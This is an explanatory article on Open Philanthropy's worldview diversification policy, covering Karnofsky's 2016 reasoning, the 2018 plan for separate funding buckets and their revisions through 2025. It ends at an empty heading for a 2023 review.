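# Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification: the 2016 strategy, its revisions and its critics

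## The 2016 decision to spread Good Ventures' money across worldviews

Worldview diversification is the policy by which Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic adviser and funder in San Francisco, divides money among causes whose supporters disagree about whom to help and how to judge success. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation pays for malaria nets, campaigns against cages for hens and research on the dangers of advanced AI, all in the same year, even though a donor with settled views on animals and the far future would probably think one of these far better than the others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the policy in a December 2016 blog post.

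### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to help donors of any size find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell started a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving, and Good Ventures became its partner. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (Karnofsky 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

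Good Ventures has no employees. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had found almost no infrastructure for donors without fixed ideas about where to give, so they built some with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff. The donors make the final decision on grants. In 2016 Open Philanthropy counted a grant as "recommended" only once Tuna and Karnofsky had approved it. Its staff still pass their recommendations to a separate funding body such as Good Ventures, which makes its own formal decision on whether to pay, according to Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists Tuna as chair of the board and Moskovitz as a member.

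The December post came at the end of the first year of giving on a large scale. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reports over $100 million in recommended grants, against less than $20 million in 2015. The main causes were these:

| Cause | Recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | a bit over $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | about $20 million |
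| Farm animal welfare | about $15 million |
| Risks from advanced AI | about $11 million |
| Climate change | about $5.5 million |
| Macroeconomic policy | about $2 million |
| Immigration policy and land use reform | $1–2 million |

The total also includes a large grant for work on using gene drives, genetic changes that spread through wild populations, to fight malaria. It excludes a further $50 million for GiveWell's top charities.

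AI was a larger commitment than its place in the table suggests. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky had made it a major priority for the year and assigned senior staff to it at the expense of other work. He explained his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He saw few grants ready to make and conceded that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile.

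### What counts as a worldview

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defines a worldview as "a set of highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, such as whether a grant will change anything, or about morality, such as how much a hen's suffering counts. They may also disagree about how to act when unsure. One donor might multiply rough probabilities by rough values and act on the result whatever it is, while another might distrust that result and prefer work with measurable effects.

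These disagreements are hard to separate. Karnofsky imagines a donor who accepts total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Because so many people could live in the future, this donor concludes that preventing global catastrophes matters most. Another donor might accept the same morality and agree that the far future outweighs the present, but still fund measurable improvements today because they think nobody can predict their own effect on the far future.

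Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. It does not mean equal shares.

### Hens and malaria nets

To show how much can depend on one moral question, Karnofsky compares two efforts Good Ventures was already funding. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to get companies to give up eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from confinement per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, she gains the equivalent of half a year of life, so each hen-life-year costs about one cent.

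A donor who values a year of hen life as highly as a year of human life will conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, while one who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters will conclude that the campaigns do no good. If a human year is worth 10 hen years, the campaigns do 1,000 times as much good per dollar, and if it is worth 100 hen years, they still do 100 times as much. The two do equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen years, and Karnofsky thinks the true ratio is unlikely to lie in so narrow a range. He accepts that both estimates are imprecise and that a proper correction for this would shrink the gap somewhat, but he does not estimate by how much. He expects similar gaps elsewhere, for example between reducing catastrophic risks and improving policy, where the numbers are much harder to estimate.

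### The case for backing one worldview

With gaps of this size, diversification looks wasteful. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, a 1% chance that it is right still makes it 100 times better in expectation (the probability-weighted average). A risk-neutral donor, who cares only about that average, should give it everything. Karnofsky accepts risk neutrality as Open Philanthropy's aim. Investors diversify because losing all their money hurts them more than doubling it helps, but a foundation that achieves nothing faces no equivalent of bankruptcy.

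The blogger Michael Dickens had made this case against Open Philanthropy in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (Dickens 2016), published on 25 April 2016, eight months before Karnofsky's post. By Open Philanthropy's own estimates, a criminal justice project it had funded averted a year in prison for about $29, while the hen campaigns averted between 38 and 250 years in a cage per dollar. To rate the two grants equally, a donor would have to regard a year in prison as 1,100 to 7,200 times as bad as a hen's year in a cage, and Dickens thought no fair weighing of interests could support that. He also did not think diminishing returns would justify the prison grants, because returns in animal advocacy would have to fall about a thousandfold first. He did not expect that until the field had grown at least tenfold, to around $100 million a year. He concluded that a big funder should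 pick a small set of causes, perhaps only one.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that Dickens was too certain about which causes were best and too optimistic about how much money they could use. He doubted he could recommend even $50 million in reasonably effective grants for AI risk in the following year. Dickens answered that committing a lot of money is one of the best ways to draw people into a field. Karnofsky agreed but thought the process was slow and unpredictable. His December argument depends on the same two points, uncertainty and diminishing returns.

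### Ten worldviews and diminishing returns

For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He then imagines a funder with ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews. A single sum does 5 units of good in the favourite worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine.

- All ten sums to the favourite: 2 × 5 = 10 units.
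- One sum to each worldview: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 units.

So an even spread does 1.4 times as much good as concentration, even though the favourite is five times as good as any other option. This result depends heavily on the factor of five. If the favourite is *b* times as good as the others, concentration yields 2*b* and an even spread yields *b* + 9, so concentration does more good whenever *b* is above 9. At the hens' figure of 10,000, concentration yields 20,000 units and an even spread yields 10,009. Karnofsky himself says that where one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, the gap probably outweighs diminishing returns.

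An uneven split would do more good than an even one. Karnofsky does not calculate the best split, so the calculation here extends his example. If ten times the money did twice the good at every scale, the good done would grow with money raised to the power 0.301 (because 10^0.301 = 2). The best split would make a further dollar do equal good in every worldview. The favourite would then receive 5^(1/0.699) = 10 times as much as each of the others, which is 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%. The total good would come to 15.7 units. If the favourite's advantage were a factor of 10,000 instead of 5, the nine other worldviews together would receive about 0.002% of the money. There is no evidence that real causes follow this curve, and Karnofsky offers the tenfold figure only as an intuition about one range of spending.

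The argument therefore depends on whether the plausible worldviews are close in expected value. Karnofsky believes they are "in the same ballpark". He sees that intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it, and he can imagine coming to favour any of these worldviews after more thought. He is also unsure about expected-value modelling itself, and leans towards what he calls cluster thinking, which means weighing several lines of argument separately and letting no single one dominate. He contrasts this with people who would back the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided. He says such people seem to leave themselves no realistic way of changing their minds.

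The hen campaigns are an awkward case for this belief. Karnofsky illustrates how doubt could be quantified with a 10% chance that chickens deserve 10% of the value of humans. Even after that discount, the hen campaigns come out about 100 times better than the nets, a gap far too large for spreading the money to be worthwhile. He can avoid this conclusion only by distrusting the multiplication, which he does because the inputs are so poorly grounded. Someone who trusts it has good reason to side with Dickens.

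Karnofsky also considers a version of the example in which the estimates contain mistakes. One of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units, and another is worth nothing. An even spread now yields at least 1,008 units, while backing the favourite yields about 208 on average. This apparently much stronger result depends on assuming that every worldview is equally likely to be the one worth 1,000 units. That assumption raises the favourite's expected value to 104 and each of the others' to about 101, so the near-equality that Dickens would dispute is already built into the example.

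### The veil of ignorance

Karnofsky is not sure that such sums make sense, because worldviews may rest on incommensurable values, with no shared scale for comparing a spared hen with a saved child. He therefore adds an argument that doesn't need one. He imagines the worldviews as different people whose values no amount of learning would change, and who negotiate before any of them knows how much money each will have. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the rest will put some of it into the causes that matter most to the others, up to the point of diminishing returns.

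On the earlier curve, a rich party who keeps all ten sums achieves 2 units for their own cause. If they honour the deal and give one sum to each of the nine others, who have nothing, each of the ten achieves 1 unit for their own cause. If each party is equally likely to be the rich one, each can expect 0.2 units without the deal and 1 unit with it.

Each person compares only outcomes for their own cause, so the argument does not rely on the 10,000 to 1 ratio and holds up better than the expected-value argument against a critic like Dickens. But the loss is limited to half only if returns fall steeply, and Karnofsky notes that cash transfers to the global poor show little sign of this. A rich party who cared most about cash transfers would lose close to nine-tenths by sharing nine-tenths of the money, and would presumably want different terms. It is also unclear why a bargain between imaginary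 people should bind a real donor. Karnofsky answers that choosing a worldview amounts to choosing which sorts of people one identifies with, and that he is deeply unsure of the choice. He calls the agreement a rough outline and admits that it differs from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which the negotiators do not know their own values either. The 2018 plan returns to fairness agreements of this kind.

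### Practical reasons

A funder already working in several causes can expand quickly if its best guess changes, because it takes years to hire people who know a cause and to help its organisations grow. Karnofsky's own best guess had changed on the risks from advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls first hearing of these risks in 2007 and guessing that the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern. He later decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and went from sceptic to advocate.

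Breadth also makes Open Philanthropy useful to other donors, many of whom share its aims but would give different weight to animals or the far future. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another. Criminal justice reform, for example, produces results that they can observe within a few years, which work on global catastrophes rarely does. A varied list of grants also helps outsiders understand the funder's motives. Karnofsky (2016) recounts in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* that when reporters speculated about why Open Philanthropy supported Fed Up, a campaign on US monetary policy, it helped to be able to point to many less puzzling grants.

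Another argument for diversification is that it helps a funder build a track record. Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based" giving, in which most grants may fail and a few large successes make up for them. A funder with a single long shot may never succeed, however good its judgement, and will learn little from the failure. With ten independent causes, each with a 10% chance of a major success, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Karnofsky warns that the real benefit is smaller, because Open Philanthropy makes few bets and uses the same style of reasoning for all of them. He also mentions morale and recruiting, but says they would not justify the policy by themselves.

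These reasons support having a presence in many causes, but they give much less support to large budgets, as Karnofsky's advice on GiveWell's top charities two weeks later shows. He tentatively guessed that saving the money for later would do more good than giving it to these charities. He imagined four independent developments, each with a 10% chance of opening up opportunities five times as good as the charities. That gives a 34% chance of at least one, and an expected value at least 1.7 times that of the charities. He thought most of the arguments for diversification no longer applied after the first $10–20 million, but he still recommended $50 million. He did not want to cut support abruptly on the basis of an unstable view. He also would have felt he was falling short ethically if he gave almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save for speculative projects (his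 example was AI).

### AI and the limits of the argument

Risks from advanced AI are one of Karnofsky's main examples of diminishing returns. The field was very small, and he judged that tens of millions of dollars a year, over a decade or so, could fund the best opportunities, help the field grow and attract other funders, and that spending much more would add little. He also thought it more likely than not that the money would have no impact. By the end of the same month, he allowed that there might be billions of dollars of AI grants to make within several years, partly because Open Philanthropy was trying to build the field that would need them.

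He recommends worldview diversification to relatively large funders who are torn between several worldviews and could transform a field under more than one of them. He does not recommend it to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

Karnofsky also offers no formula for the shares. The working rule in 2016 was to fund each cause until returns fell steeply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff roughly compared grants with giving cash to very poor people. When they could not make that comparison, they asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the people and organisations working on the cause. They accepted "reasonably strong" grants for especially promising or neglected causes and looked for "very strong" ones for the rest.

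This loose rule could work because money was not yet scarce. Good Ventures had budgeted 5% of its available capital for the year, and Karnofsky reports that grants fell well short of that, so a grant to help hens did not have to displace one for AI safety or malaria. He expected harder choices as giving grew. One of his goals for 2017 was to publish better-developed views on which worldviews Open Philanthropy found most plausible and how it would divide money among them.

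## The January 2018 plan for separate buckets of money

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, which gave a fuller account of how to divide the money. He proposed splitting Good Ventures' capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants, and gave rough figures for a few of them. The figures were guesses about what he would recommend over the next one to five years, and he warned that they could easily change. He expected to be fairly confident of the shares only by the time giving peaked, which might be more than ten years away.

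Karnofsky wanted to replace what he calls the default approach. A funder using it chooses a single measure of good, such as lives improved per dollar, estimates how every cause would score on it, and funds the highest-scoring grants first. Whether to make a grant now or save the money depends on the "last dollar", meaning the good that the saved money would do when the funder eventually spent it. Karnofsky took this method seriously. According to a transcript from GiveWell (2018), he told an audience in New York in December 2017 that if the best option can absorb all the money, the starting assumption should be that it gets all of it.

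### The three worldviews

Karnofsky sorts worldviews by how much animals count and how far ahead a funder should look.

On an animal-inclusive view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help cheaply have at least 1% of the moral weight of a human. People who hold this view are willing to put explicit numbers on animals' importance despite knowing very little. On a human-centric view, animals in practice count for nothing. Someone might hold this view because they distrust numbers based on so little knowledge and prefer convention, or because they think people have special obligations to other people. Karnofsky leaves out confidence that animals are not conscious as a reason, because he thinks no existing evidence could justify it. He would handle doubts about consciousness with ordinary probabilities.

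A long-termist judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. In Karnofsky's version, long-termists think bringing a happy person into existence is worth at least 1% as much as raising someone from low to high wellbeing. They are also comfortable acting on speculative claims, such as the claim that a donor can noticeably change the chance of a vast and flourishing future. A near-termist doubts this ethical view, the speculative claims or both. They might count only benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or count future generations up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. They can still support work against global catastrophes, since a large enough disaster would kill many people alive now.

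These two divisions give four combinations, but Karnofsky treats the two long-termist ones as nearly the same. He thinks both can judge grants by their effect on the odds that civilisation becomes "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust". Long-termists would then make much the same grants whether or not they care about animals. This assumes that an enlightened civilisation would treat animals well, or at least that a funder today could do little more for them in another way. Merging the long-termist combinations leaves three main worldviews: long-termist, near-termist human-centric and near-termist animal-inclusive. Karnofsky calls both divisions crude simplifications, though he believes most people fall on one side of each.

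### Objections to the default approach

The default approach needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the result. In one of Karnofsky's hypothetical examples, $500 improves either one year of human life or 500,000 years of chicken life. Suppose a donor facing these prices thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and that it does not matter at all. On the second view, a human is worth an "astronomical" number of chickens, shown in the table as one billion.

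| Unit of value | If chickens matter 1% as much | If chickens do not matter | Average at even odds | Better use of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human life | A chicken is worth 0.01 | A chicken is worth 0 | A chicken is worth 0.005 | Chickens, by 2,500 times |
| One chicken life | A human is worth 100 | A human is worth 1 billion | A human is worth about 500 million | Humans, by about 1,000 times |

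The donor's beliefs are the same in both rows, but the human-centric view adds nothing to the average when the unit is human lives and supplies almost all of it when the unit is chicken lives. Later writers call this the moral two envelopes problem. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* examines whether it affects the estimates of animals' moral weight made by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Karnofsky finds it more natural to measure in human lives, but he knows of no clear principle for choosing a unit, and the two views may be incommensurable.

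If the only uncertainty is how much pain a chicken feels, it makes sense to hold the human unit fixed, because people know from their own experience how bad pain is. This argument is weaker against someone who accepts that hens suffer but still thinks people owe more to each other than to hens, which is one of the human-centric positions Karnofsky kept.

Another difficulty concerns people who distrust the calculation itself. Suppose a sceptic says that nobody should redirect a fortune based on guessed moral weights. A funder using the default approach would turn this doubt into a probability and discount the animal estimates by it, and the calculation would still favour the hens, as it did in the 2016 example. Karnofsky calls this question-begging, because the funder uses the disputed method to decide whether to trust it. The same problem arises for someone suspicious of speculation about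 the far future, where the numbers are much bigger. A year earlier, Karnofsky had already rejected the suggestion that he could put a probability on being "misguided in a fundamental way" and carry on calculating. He does not claim to have a neutral alternative, and a funder who reserves money for the sceptic also takes a side, though a less extreme one.

Karnofsky extends his $500 example to a funder with $100 million. A dollar spent on cage-free reforms improves 1,000 years of chicken life, which at 0.5% of human value equals 5 human years. A dollar given to GiveWell's charities improves 0.002 of a human year. The funder then finds a chance to improve 2 million human years for $1 million, perhaps by paying for a promising treatment for a rare disease that nobody else will fund. That is 2 human years per dollar, 1,000 times better than the usual human-centric grant. Under the default approach,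 the funder should still turn it down, because a dollar spent on cage-free reforms improves the equivalent of 5 human years.

Karnofsky thinks the intuitive case for spending the money is strong. Under his "outlier opportunities" principle, a funder should accept a modest and ordinary loss by the standards of one plausible worldview to gain something huge and unusual by the standards of another. Here the hens would lose 1% of the money. Someone who trusts the 0.5% figure will answer that the funder has given up the equivalent of 5 million human years to gain 2 million. The example therefore persuades mainly people who already doubt the exchange rate, and Karnofsky allows that some version of the principle may follow from incommensurability. The example also justifies only spending $1 million on a rare chance, not creating a permanent bucket. He suggests that the first money spent under any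 worldview might often count as an outlier, because it pays for staff and the best grants, but he calls this highly debatable.

Karnofsky's remaining objection to the default approach is practical. He expected it to commit Open Philanthropy almost entirely to animals if only the near term counted, and to the long-term future if the long term counted too. In the first case Open Philanthropy would depend on a few tiny fields and have much less hope of influencing other philanthropists. In the second it could seldom tell whether its grants had worked. The choice would also be unstable. In another talk that GiveWell (2018) published, given in San Francisco a few weeks before the post, he said it would be a shame to pass up half of the outstanding opportunities because of a best guess about one "very hazy question" on which he could change his mind every week.

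### Setting the size of each bucket

The simplest alternative would be to give each worldview an equal share. Karnofsky calls this idea "blunt and unprincipled", but he starts from it and then looks for reasons to depart from it.

One obvious criterion for dividing the money is credence. A worldview should get more if the funder thinks they would be more likely to endorse it after long reflection. But Karnofsky also wants to consider how much is at stake if a worldview is right. He imagines a funder with 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, where B's opportunities, if B is correct, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A is correct. Dividing the money by credence gives B 20%. Multiplying credence by stakes gives B a weight of 200 against 0.8 for A, or 99.6% of the money. Karnofsky expected a compromise in which worldviews with high stakes get more than their credence alone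 would suggest but less than the default approach would give them. Almost any share between 20% and 100% fits that description. Comparing stakes also requires a common scale, which may not exist, and he gives this doubt as a reason for compromising.

Fairness agreements build on the imaginary bargain in the 2016 post. In one example, a representative of the long-termist worldview and a representative of the near-termist one make a deal before either knows anything about the dangers facing civilisation. The long-termist receives extra money if the risk of permanent collapse within 100 years turns out to be above some level X, and the near-termist does if it is below a lower level Y. Both can expect to gain, because money moves to whoever can do more with it by their own standards. The funder then estimates the actual risk and divides the money as the deal would have required.

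Nobody can observe what X and Y would have been, so the funder has to guess them after learning about the risks. Suppose the risk now looks like 10%. If the two negotiators would have expected 1%, the long-termist should collect, but if they would have expected 30%, the near-termist should. Karnofsky mentions several formal methods that might help, including "minimax relative concession", which means choosing the split that minimises the largest proportional sacrifice by any party. He also considers giving more to worldviews that other philanthropists neglect. If 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, it might be fairer to favour the other. He describes his thinking on all this as quite unsettled.

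The plan also includes buckets for practical purposes, such as building expertise in science. This spending might not be the best use of money by the direct standards of any worldview.

These considerations can conflict, and Karnofsky gives no rule for combining them. Farm animal welfare, for example, has enormous stakes by animal-inclusive standards and few other donors, which are both reasons to give it a large share. But the field is very small, and a heavy commitment to it could make Open Philanthropy less useful to other donors. Karnofsky expected to recommend a "substantial" allocation, no smaller than the existing one, but left open whether it would grow.

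Open Philanthropy envisioned interested staff writing down the shares they preferred, discussing their differences and perhaps entering their assumptions in a common spreadsheet, which would show the median answers. Tuna and Moskovitz would then decide. The spreadsheet could show where people disagreed, but staff would still have to judge how to weigh the stakes against credence.

### At least half for the long-term future

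Karnofsky expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist work. That money could fund work on AI and pandemics, efforts to prevent war between major powers, and help for governments making decisions about new technology.

He gave several reasons for so large a share. The work looked strong whatever one thinks about animals, few philanthropists funded it, and the default approach would favour it heavily because so many people could live in the future. He also thought fairness agreements would favour it, since the opportunities seemed surprisingly good. He based this on his views about transformative AI, arguing that if they were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the distant future.

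Those views were tentative. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called his estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years "moderately robust" and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He put limited weight on surveys of AI researchers and relied more on detailed discussions with a small group of technical advisers, chiefly his friends Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He did not think he could make the case highly convincing in writing.

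He also had ethical doubts, because his own intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that many happy people exist in the future. But he saw a chance of "easily over 10%" that he would come to believe preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of the lives saved today would suggest. Multiplying these figures gives a factor of at least 100 billion, so his doubt makes almost no difference to the result. He had just described this kind of calculation as unfair to sceptics. He let it raise the long-termist share, but only to 50%, a limit he set by judgement.

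### Policy and science

Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research over the next five years or so. He wanted Open Philanthropy to keep skilled staff and advisers in both fields, so that it could recognise good opportunities under any worldview and be useful to new donors. He thought it could take about $20 million a year to attract the best people in some policy causes.

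The two minimums together came to at least half of the 2017 level of grants. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that he expected that year's grants to total between $100 million and $200 million, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities. The minimums were easier to meet because total giving was going to rise and because one grant could serve two purposes. Research on pandemics, for example, could strengthen the science programme and also count as long-termist work.

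### Straightforward charity and the $75 million

About 10% of capital would go to what Karnofsky calls "straightforward charity", meaning gifts that plainly help people in need and do not depend on exotic claims. For the near future, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. A near-termist, human-centric bucket would not necessarily fund this kind of giving, because someone trying to help as many living people as possible might choose something unconventional, such as reducing the risk of a global catastrophe.

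Karnofsky admits that he had no fully satisfying explanation of why the bucket for straightforward charity mattered. He tends to trust people more when they make real sacrifices for causes that anyone can recognise as good, and he thought an earlier version of himself would have distrusted a funder who made none. The other members of Open Philanthropy's board, including Tuna and Moskovitz, shared his intuition but generally not his reasoning. He thought they would agree that they would worry more about deceiving themselves without such giving. A share below 1% seemed clearly too small to him, and a share above 50% seemed clearly too large if other grants were likely to do far more good. He considered 10% a reasonable minimum, and would top up the bucket only if the other buckets gave less than that to straightforward charity.

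To turn this share into a sum for 2017, he divided it in half:

- **Fixed half:** 5% of each year's total giving. Karnofsky thought that a funder shows commitment by giving every year, and that past gifts are not enough.
- **Flexible half:** 5% of all available capital, to spend whenever it would do the most good. Open Philanthropy offered GiveWell a range of speeds, from using this money up in 5 years to making it last for 50 or more. GiveWell chose one near the fast end. It thought that giving early was worth more than the expected investment returns, but it wanted to keep something back for unexpectedly good opportunities.

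Open Philanthropy added the two amounts for 2017 and subtracted what it had already set aside for GiveWell's running costs and for developing new charities. It then checked that the change from the previous year was not too abrupt and rounded the result to $75 million. The fixed half could have supplied only a small part of this, since 5% of even $275 million is less than $14 million.

The total was up from $50 million in 2016. GiveWell's *Our top charities for giving season 2017* (2017) says the total came from discussions about dividing money across years and causes, and did not depend on how much the charities could use. Karnofsky said in New York that it would fill less than half of their funding gap. GiveWell did decide which charities to recommend for the money. It proposed $27.9 million for Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine in the malaria season, and $15.2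 million for the Deworm the World Initiative. It proposed only $2.5 million from Good Ventures for the Against Malaria Foundation, and directed other donors there instead.

The method continued into a second year. Karnofsky (2018), in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, reports that GiveWell now aimed to spend the flexible half within 15 years and recommended $64 million.

### Separate funding bars

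Dividing the money into buckets meant giving up a single funding bar. Open Philanthropy had previously compared grants with cash transfers. For grants that mainly helped Americans, that meant requiring an economic return of more than 100 times the cost. By the end of 2016, Karnofsky suspected that the last dollar would beat that bar, but his guess depended on too many unresolved questions to be of much use for judging particular grants.

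Under the new plan, each bucket has its own last dollar. Staff compare a long-termist grant with the weakest long-termist grant they would otherwise make, so they do not need to weigh it against helping hens or buying malaria nets. Karnofsky thought this would make it much easier to estimate the bar for funding in each bucket. Open Philanthropy may therefore fund a grant from one bucket while turning down a grant from another that would do more good, if there is a common scale for comparing them.

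The plan also changed who makes which decisions. Senior staff who work across causes would recommend budgets, and specialists would choose most of the grants within them. Karnofsky had told the New York audience that specialists would have too strong an incentive to oversell their grants if their funding depended on each grant beating those in other causes. He also wanted budgets to stay fairly stable from year to year so that specialists could plan, and preferred to spread large cuts over several years.

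## How the buckets changed from 2018 to 2026

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reports no result from the staff spreadsheet exercise suggested in the January 2018 plan. Open Philanthropy worked that year on the narrower question of whether to expand near-termist budgets or save the money for long-termist work, which had fewer grants ready to make. It decided to save more for the time being and kept most budgets level. It granted well over $100 million to its main causes, and about $70 million more to support GiveWell's top charities and develop new ones.

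Karnofsky hoped to explain this decision within months, but he planned little further work on the shares in 2019. New researchers would instead examine the debatable beliefs behind them, such as his view that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. He called this work "worldview investigations" and wanted thorough write-ups of one or two of these beliefs by 2020.

### Three buckets in practice

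Open Philanthropy was hoping to raise its giving towards a peak and wanted to know which worldviews should get most of the new money. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst, wrote the report on when transformative AI might arrive because she considered its timing about the most urgent factual question that could affect the answer. She explains this in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy.

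The three worldviews of 2018 were still the main buckets, but Cotra thought the staff behind them differed more in method than in moral doctrine. Near-termist staff cared about future generations, and valued eradicating malaria partly for the sake of people not yet born, but they would not follow the argument that the future is so large that little else matters. Cotra compared that argument to a "train going to crazy town", which near-termists leave early and long-termists stay on. Near-termist staff worked like economists, listing hundreds of possible causes and estimating how many lives each would improve per dollar. Long-termist staff made far fewer such estimates. Some of their causes had only about ten people working on them, so they spent most of their effort persuading others that the work was worth doing.

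Cotra also limits one of the main arguments of 2016, diminishing returns. She thinks it explains why a long-termist should fund biosecurity as well as AI safety, but not why a funder should divide money between long-termist and near-termist work. On the long-termist view, the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, so even a small chance of protecting it, or simply saving the money, would do more good than anything that helps people today. Giving this view only 1% credence reduces the difference by two orders of magnitude, which leaves at least eight. Cotra's own case for dividing the money is partly practical. She saw Open Philanthropy as a bet on a new kind of thoughtful, impartial giving, and did not want the whole bet to fail because the money had gone to work whose effects people might not live to see.

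Cotra would have combined three ways of setting the shares: by credence, by stakes (which would give everything to the long-termists) and by fairness agreements. She suggested limiting fairness agreements to perhaps a quarter of the money, because nobody knows what the imaginary negotiators would have expected. Her favourite baseline was what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy believed in about 2010. If they were later surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, the animal-inclusive worldview should get a larger share. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that this baseline seemed arbitrary. An earlier baseline, set before knowing the size of the universe, has stranger results. A long-termist would have traded away almost all influence in small universes for more influence in the largest ones, and might now owe most of their money to the other worldviews. Cotra would let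 this reduce the long-termist share, but not to zero.

By 2021, she said, Open Philanthropy was moving towards 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each in its own units, then argue about qualities that the estimate left out, such as how quickly they would learn whether the work was succeeding and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Better vaccine manufacturing does well on both counts, while paying for someone with no track record to get a machine learning degree, in the hope that they will work on AI safety, does worse and would need a higher estimate. Two long-termist buckets could therefore face different standards.

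### Two portfolios and a change of name

Open Philanthropy simplified its management structure in June 2021, when it promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky and divided its work between them. According to *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and efforts to recruit people to work on the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform under the name Global Health and Wellbeing. Open Philanthropy dropped the label "near-termist" for this work because the term wrongly implied placing no value on future generations.

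The division now depended more on evidence than on time. Berger's side gave more weight to track records and generally expected recognisable results within about ten years. Its staff judged grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing, while long-termist staff judged them by how much they raised the chance of a good and very long-lasting future. Animals and humans shared a portfolio, although the split between them had been one of the two main divisions in the 2018 plan.

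In 2023 Open Philanthropy also renamed its long-termist side Global Catastrophic Risks. According to Open Philanthropy (2024), the old name implied that AI and pandemics were only long-term problems, when both could threaten many people's lives in the near future.

The new name makes it easier for people to support the work without accepting long-termism. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for building the long-termist community, had argued for such a shift in a memo she drafted in July 2022 and later published (Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*). "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She thought many people recruiting in the name of long-termism mainly wanted others to work on AI or other catastrophic risks, and that they should say so.

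*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) describes two possible drawbacks of the change. A long-termist will regard a disaster that kills 99% of humanity as vastly less bad than extinction if the survivors recover, but "global catastrophe" covers both. The term also leaves out ways of improving the future that do not prevent a disaster, such as reforming institutions or saving money for later donors. Barnes suspected that several organisations had made the change for public relations reasons, and thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people for one reason while acting on another. Zabel replied that public relations was not her main motive and that she had moved further towards the new term as she came to expect advanced AI sooner.

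Barnes also raised a problem for worldview diversification. If preventing catastrophes is the cheapest way to help people alive today, a near-termist should fund it too, and choosing between AI safety and malaria nets becomes a question of cost-effectiveness. He guessed it was not, at least compared with helping farmed animals, but he had not done the calculation. In the replies, Ian David Moss reported that rough estimates at the Effective Institutions Project found catastrophe prevention hard to beat even over ten years, though they left out animals. Karnofsky had already accepted in 2018 that near-termists could support such work. But under the new name, the size of the portfolio is a poor guide to how much weight the funder gives future people.

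In October 2025, Open Philanthropy also renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Most of the programme's grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), but the new name also covered other work to help humanity through the transition to transformative AI.

### The 2023 review of the shares

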